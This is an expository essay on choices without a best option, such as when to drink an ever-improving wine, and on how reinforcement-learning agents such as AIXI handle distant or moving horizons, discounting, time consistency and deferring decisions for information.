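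According to Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing*, Roy Sorensen holds that any choice is irrational when no option is best, which would make every date for drinking the wine wrong. This view puts drinking a superb wine on day 1,000 in the same category as never opening it. Arntzenius and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking the choices instead of asking which are rational outright. Someone who can choose any finite lifespan does better to ask for two years than for one, and better still to ask for three. Calling all the choices irrational adds nothing to this ranking.

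A more popular answer is that the drinker may choose any date that is good enough. Tucker lists Pollock's 1983 article among several works that take this view of choices without a best option. Philosophers often call settling for a good enough option "satisficing", but Tucker thinks the word is misleading here because a true satisficer wants only a certain amount, whereas this drinker wants as much as possible and settles for less because there is no maximum.

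The common objection to satisficing is that if day 11 is better than day 10, the drinker has a reason to choose day 11, and choosing day 10 is appropriate only if something counts against day 11. Tucker thinks settling is justified because there is no best date. That may explain why the drinker is allowed to stop somewhere, but it is equally true whichever date the drinker considers, so it can't count against waiting one more day.

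It also doesn't specify how good is good enough, which is again the problem of choosing an epsilon. When the payments have a ceiling, Arntzenius and colleagues offer only the vague advice to pick a large number, which brings the drinker close to the ceiling. The linear rule has no ceiling, and they say even this advice then makes sense only relative to an arbitrary threshold.

The third answer is to adopt a plan and keep to it. The objection is that the drinker will want to change the plan when the day comes. Once Eve has taken a million pieces as planned, for example, taking one more would be better, and the plan gives her no reason to refuse it. The drinker could solve this problem with a binding commitment, such as inviting friends to share the bottle on day 10, if cancelling would be too embarrassing. That guarantees that someone will drink the wine, but the date is still arbitrary because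 no date is best.

The last answer is to deny that anything can be valuable without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. Arntzenius and colleagues regard a ban on such value as ad hoc and a last resort. They imagine a Methuselah who would give up a certain dollar for any chance, however small, of a longer life, provided the extension is long enough. If a one-in-a-million chance of n more years is worth more to him than a dollar, then those years are worth more than a million times as much to him as the dollar. The same reasoning applies to any smaller chance, so his utility has no upper limit. Arntzenius and colleagues find his preferences perfectly coherent.

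Someone who finds Methuselah unreasonable might still accept the ban, but it would not settle when to drink. The bounded rule already satisfies the ban, since no bottle is ever worth more than 1, but day 11 is still better than day 10, and waiting still looks best every morning. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same point about lifespans. If the value of a longer life rises towards a ceiling without reaching it, there is still no answer to how long a life one should choose. A ceiling does limit the loss from stopping, which is less than a thousandth from day 10 on. There would be a best date only if the wine stopped improving or the drinker stopped tasting the difference.

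### The answers as formal criteria

Each answer corresponds to one of the formal approaches, and none supplies a best policy for the bounded rule.

| Answer | Formal counterpart | Does the drinker ever drink? |
|---|---|---|
| Every date is wrong | Overtaking, with Gale's standard for a best policy | The answer does not say |
| Any good enough date | Epsilon-optimality under total reward | Yes, if the drinker stops at the first date that is good enough |
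| Keep to a plan | Total reward, applied once to whole policies | Yes, on the planned date |
| Bound the value | Total reward, with bounded payments | No, if the drinker values waiting each morning by the best still to come |

Arntzenius and colleagues propose a ranking that orders the dates as overtaking does but does not require a best one. Satisficing and keeping to a plan also drop that requirement. In both cases, the drinker eventually takes an action that is not conserving, because opening the bottle gives up the small improvement still to come. Only the ban on unbounded value is meant to preserve the search for a best policy, and it changes the rewards instead of the criterion.

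If a bottle follows the bounded rule, discounting gives its drinker a best date to open it, without any threshold. Landesman's trustees have no justification for impatience, so they could use a discount factor only to represent the risk of losing the fund.

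## Artificial agents with distant or moving horizons, 2003 to 2026

Pollock's drinker can open the bottle without a rule that justifies the date, but the designer of an artificial agent has to write the rule in advance. Earlier researchers could choose a criterion that suited the problem, such as average reward for a warehouse. In general reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards in an environment it doesn't know, so one criterion has to work in every environment, including those where waiting longer always brings more reward.

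### Immortal agents are lazy

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI as a mathematical ideal of such an agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It learns by comparing these environments with its observations and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters, although no computer could run it exactly.

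Hutter gives AIXI a finite lifetime of m steps, mainly because the total reward may not converge as m grows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists a specified time horizon or discounting scheme among the core assumptions behind AIXI's optimality.

Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter explains what can go wrong without a finite lifetime. Suppose that √l consecutive days of work earn an agent l days of holiday, and that each day of holiday brings a reward of 1 and each day of work brings 0. An agent with a lifetime of 110 days should work for 10 days and then rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and then rest for 10,000. Alternating two days of work with four days of holiday would bring a reward on only two thirds of the days. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent works before its first holiday, and in the limit it works forever and its total reward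 is 0.

Learning the holiday rule by trial and error does not help AIXI. Hutter expects it to discover the rule and then work forever, as an agent that knew the rule from the start would.

An immortal agent could do much better by alternating work and rest, with n days of work and then n² days of rest in the nth round. Its average reward would be 0.875 after ten rounds and 0.985 after a hundred, and would tend to 1. As in Chakravarty's savings model, the trouble comes from following the limit of the best finite plans.

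Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) makes the same point with a cash-out problem in which the payment on step k is (k−1)/k.

In the 2003 paper, Hutter conjectured that an infinite horizon would work in environments where, roughly, what happens at one time has little effect on distant times. Otherwise he suggested a lifetime that is very large but simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16) steps. He was unsure whether the exact choice would matter much. It matters a great deal in the cash-out problem, where an agent with this lifetime would wait for a number of days that has almost 20,000 digits. Choosing the lifetime m is also a cash-out problem for the designer, because a lifetime of m + 1 always brings a larger payment than m.

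### Four horizons for one prize

A horizon can be something other than a fixed lifetime. The table shows four agents facing the linear rule, under which the payment on day t is t.

| Horizon | Weight that the agent, on day s, gives a reward on day t | Plan on day 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to day 100, then 0 | cash on day 100 | cashes on day 100 |
| Moving window | 1 up to day s + 100, then 0 | cash on day 100 | never cashes |
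| Calendar weights | (t+1)^(−1.01) | cash on day 100 | cashes on day 100 |
| Hyperbolic weights on delay | 1/(1 + 0.01(t − s)) | wait without limit | cashes on day 100 |

An agent with a moving 100-day window, offered a reward that grows the longer it waits, plans on day 0 to collect on day 100. On day 1 it plans to collect on day 101. It postpones again each day and never collects. A shorter window doesn't help unless it covers only today. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe an agent that looks only at today and tomorrow and can take a reward of 1/2 on the first day, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on. It passes up 1/2 for 2/3, then 2/3 for 3/4, and never receives anything.

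Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also use a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because few strategic games reward delay in this way.

The same window works well in the rising-income problem, which doesn't reward delay in this way either. An agent at level 9 that counts today and the next 99 days gets 100 × 0.9 = 90 by accepting and 99 × 10/11 = 90 by moving up first. At level 10 it strictly prefers to accept. Climbing reduces income at first, and the time needed to recover the loss grows with the level until it exceeds the window. In the cash-out problem, waiting involves no such loss, so another day always looks worthwhile.

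**Calendar weights.** Each date has a weight w(t), fixed in advance, and the agent looks for the date with the highest w(t) · g(t). A discount factor is the special case w(t) = γ^t. Because the weights don't change as the days pass, the agent keeps to its plan.

A best date exists only if the weights fall fast enough. With the weights in the table, the score t/(t+1)^1.01 peaks on day 100. With w(t) = 1/(t+1), the score t/(t+1) keeps rising towards 1, so no date is best. Under the exponential rule, the payments grow faster than any weight of the form (t+1)^(−a) falls, so again no date is best.

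Hutter preferred the weight 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints t. These weights have a finite sum, so some date is best under the bounded rule. No date is best under the linear rule, because round numbers such as 2^1000 have very short programs for their size, and there are ever larger numbers like them, so the scores have no upper limit. Hutter's theory excludes this case because it assumes bounded rewards.

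Hyperbolic weights depend only on the delay d and have the form 1/(1 + κd). Economists use them to model people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, once the 30 days have passed, take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. With κ = 0.2, the weights reproduce this reversal.

Under the linear rule, an agent on day t gives the plan of waiting d more days the score

(t + d)/(1 + κd)

As d grows, the score approaches 1/κ, which is 100 for κ = 0.01. While the payment is below 100, the score rises with d, so every delay scores lower than a longer one and the agent has no best plan. On day 50, for example, cashing scores 50, waiting another 100 days scores 75 and waiting another 1,000 days scores about 95. On day 100 all dates tie, and from day 101 on cashing is strictly best. The agent therefore cashes on day 100, or on day 101 if it breaks the tie by waiting.

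The agent eventually cashes because it never values waiting at more than 100, and the payment eventually reaches 100. Under the exponential rule with r = 0.1, the value of waiting has no upper limit. Even with κ = 1, which halves the weight of a reward one day away, the agent values a payment 40 days away at 1.10 times today's payment. This is true every day, so the agent never cashes.

Hyperbolic weights can also make an agent put off a task whose reward comes late. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) simulated an agent that could take a small reward at each step or work for many steps in a row towards a very large one, and with hyperbolic weights the agent procrastinated.

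### Which weights keep a plan

Lattimore and Hutter proved which weights prevent such changes of plan. An agent that uses a new list of weights each day keeps its plans in every environment if and only if each day's list, over the days still to come, is a multiple of the day 0 list.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of plans. Conversely, for any two dates, we can choose a reward on each so that the agent is indifferent between them on day 0. If the agent never changes its plans, it must still be indifferent later, so the ratio between the weights of the two dates must stay the same.

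A fixed lifetime passes this test. The moving window fails because day 101 has weight 0 viewed from day 0 and weight 1 viewed from day 1, and no multiple of 0 is 1. Hyperbolic weights also fail. With κ = 0.01, the weight of day 101 is 0.995 times that of day 100 when viewed from day 0, but 0.990 times when viewed from day 100.

If the weights depend only on the delay, the theorem requires a constant ratio between each day's weight and the next. Only exponential discounting meets this condition, a result Robert Strotz had published in the 1950s.

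Small day-to-day changes in the weights cause only limited loss. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, measured by the day-0 weights, is at most about the sum of these changes up to a date after which little reward remains. Rounding errors in a discount factor therefore cannot cause endless delay. The moving window changes one day's weight from 0 to 1 every day, so the bound soon exceeds the most the agent could lose.

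Keeping a plan is useful only if a best plan exists. Lattimore and Hutter show that one does if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and observations, and the weights have a finite sum. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) relies on this result for an infinite-horizon version of AIXI.

Lattimore and Hutter also extend the result to weights with an infinite sum, including no discounting at all, provided that the expected future reward of every policy shrinks to zero over time. As they word it, this condition is too weak. In the undiscounted cash-out problem with the bounded rule, an agent receives nothing more after cashing out, and an agent that never cashes out receives nothing at all. Every policy therefore meets the condition, yet none is best. The condition would have to apply to the most that the agent could still obtain, which stays at 1 for as long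 as it waits.

### How far ahead an agent looks

Hutter (2006) measures how far ahead an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of upcoming steps that hold half of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.99, this is 69 steps at any age. If step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the effective horizon at step k is k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter finds this appealing because people of age k rarely seem to plan more than k years ahead. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, extend the definition from half to any share of the weight, and Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, tabulates discount functions with their effective horizons.

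A growing horizon makes older agents more patient. Suppose a linear-rule prize first appears on the agent's kth day, when it is worth 0. With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the best wait is k or k + 1 days, so an agent on its 10th day waits 10 or 11 days and one on its 1,000th waits 1,000 or 1,001. With a discount factor, the best wait is the same at any age.

An agent with a long effective horizon does not always wait long. The calendar weights in the table give an effective horizon of about 10^30 times the agent's age, yet the agent cashes on day 100. The value of a single payment depends only on the weight of the day it arrives, and the weights fall just fast enough to make day 100 the best. The long horizon matters for an income, because its value depends on the weights of all later days. In the rising-income problem, the same weights lead the agent to climb to about level 98, compared with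 9 or 10 at γ = 0.99.

A growing horizon also makes learning harder. Lattimore and Hutter show that with a discount factor, some agent can come close to the best possible value, on average over time, in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent. No agent can do this with the weights 1/(k(k+1)), which make the horizon grow.

Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1/2 a day and another gives slightly less, but the second action might unlock a reward of 1 a day if the agent keeps taking it from day t to day 2t. An agent whose horizon grows with its age takes that reward into account however late it comes. To rule it out, the agent would have to repeat these long tests forever, and each test lowers its average reward by a fixed amount. An agent with a constant horizon can spend a vanishing share of its time on tests.

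Leike studied an agent that picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. He proved that the value the agent obtains approaches the best possible in the long run. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its total shortfall grows more slowly than time. The waiting problems fail this condition because an agent cannot undo cashing too early or accepting a low income.

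### What the agent expects of itself

An agent that looks only n days ahead may still delay endlessly, even though a policy that doesn't cash within n days is worth nothing to it and it therefore has reason to switch to one that does.

The moving window is a counterexample for every n above 0. The argument assumes that the agent values the policy it will actually follow, but the window agent values a plan that it will abandon tomorrow, and every day it finds such a plan satisfactory. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls this kind of inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions.

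Now suppose the agent predicts its later choices correctly and considers only today and the next 10 days. It should wait if it will cash within the next 10 days and cash now otherwise. For this to hold every day, the days on which it would cash must be exactly 11 days apart. For example, it might be disposed to cash on days 3, 14, 25 and so on. On day 0 it expects to cash on day 3, so it waits. On day 3 the next such day is day 14, which is beyond its horizon, so it cashes.

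If every payment is positive, there are 11 patterns of this kind, and the agent cashes by day 10 in each of them. The claim that a limited view is safe therefore holds for an agent that correctly forecasts its own choices. The criterion doesn't determine which of the 11 patterns the agent will follow, and a longer window allows the agent to cash later but doesn't ensure that it will. If the window has no end, no such pattern exists, as with the generations of savers.

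In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter use game theory to show that an agent that knows its weights are inconsistent still has a rational policy. Such an agent might give up some reward to commit itself in advance. The moving-window agent in the table would gain from committing on day 0 to cashing in on day 100, but only if it knew it would otherwise change its mind.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox of 2013, an agent also waits forever, but only because it trusts its successors. The agent wants someone to press a button on some day, and no day is better than another. It can press the button now or leave it to its successor, which may be the agent itself tomorrow. Each agent acts only on what it can prove will get the button pressed, and it trusts its successor to do the same. It therefore concludes that leaving the button to the successor is good enough. Every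 successor concludes the same, and nobody presses the button. The problem does have a best policy, since pressing the button on any day would be optimal.

### Waiting for information

An agent may also have reason to wait when the reward itself doesn't grow. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study decisions in which the agent's information improves at each new stage while some of its options expire. Their model, a maturing Markov decision process, has a fixed number of stages.

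Suppose a shop must order one of two products and earns 10 if it picks the one customers will want and 0 otherwise. If it orders now, it has to guess and expects to earn 5. If it waits for a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, it expects to earn 8. The forecast is worth 3, so the shop should wait if ordering late costs less than 3 extra and order now if it costs more.

Liu and colleagues generalize this comparison. At each stage, they separate the actions that are about to expire from those that will remain available. If the information is worth at least as much as the greatest loss from delaying a remaining action, the agent can find a best decision by considering only the expiring actions, including moving on to the next stage. Otherwise, it must also consider any remaining action that beats the best expiring one.

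They tested this on a simulated stock-ordering problem in which a cheap supplier stops taking orders before the forecast improves, while a more expensive one stays available. If late orders carry no surcharge, there is no reason to use the expensive supplier early. The researchers calculated that ordering from it early becomes worthwhile in some situations once the surcharge reaches about 0.54 per unit. Even at a surcharge of 1, a learning agent that could only order from the expensive supplier late outperformed one that could also order from it early. Liu and colleagues suggest that having fewer options made learning easier, even though the restriction ruled out some of the best early orders.

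Unlike the cash-out problem, these processes have a last stage that forces a decision. Without one, waiting for information can also go on forever. If each day brought a free forecast that halved the shop's chance of picking the wrong product, its expected earnings from ordering would follow the bounded rule on a larger scale, rising from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 and approaching 10 without reaching it.
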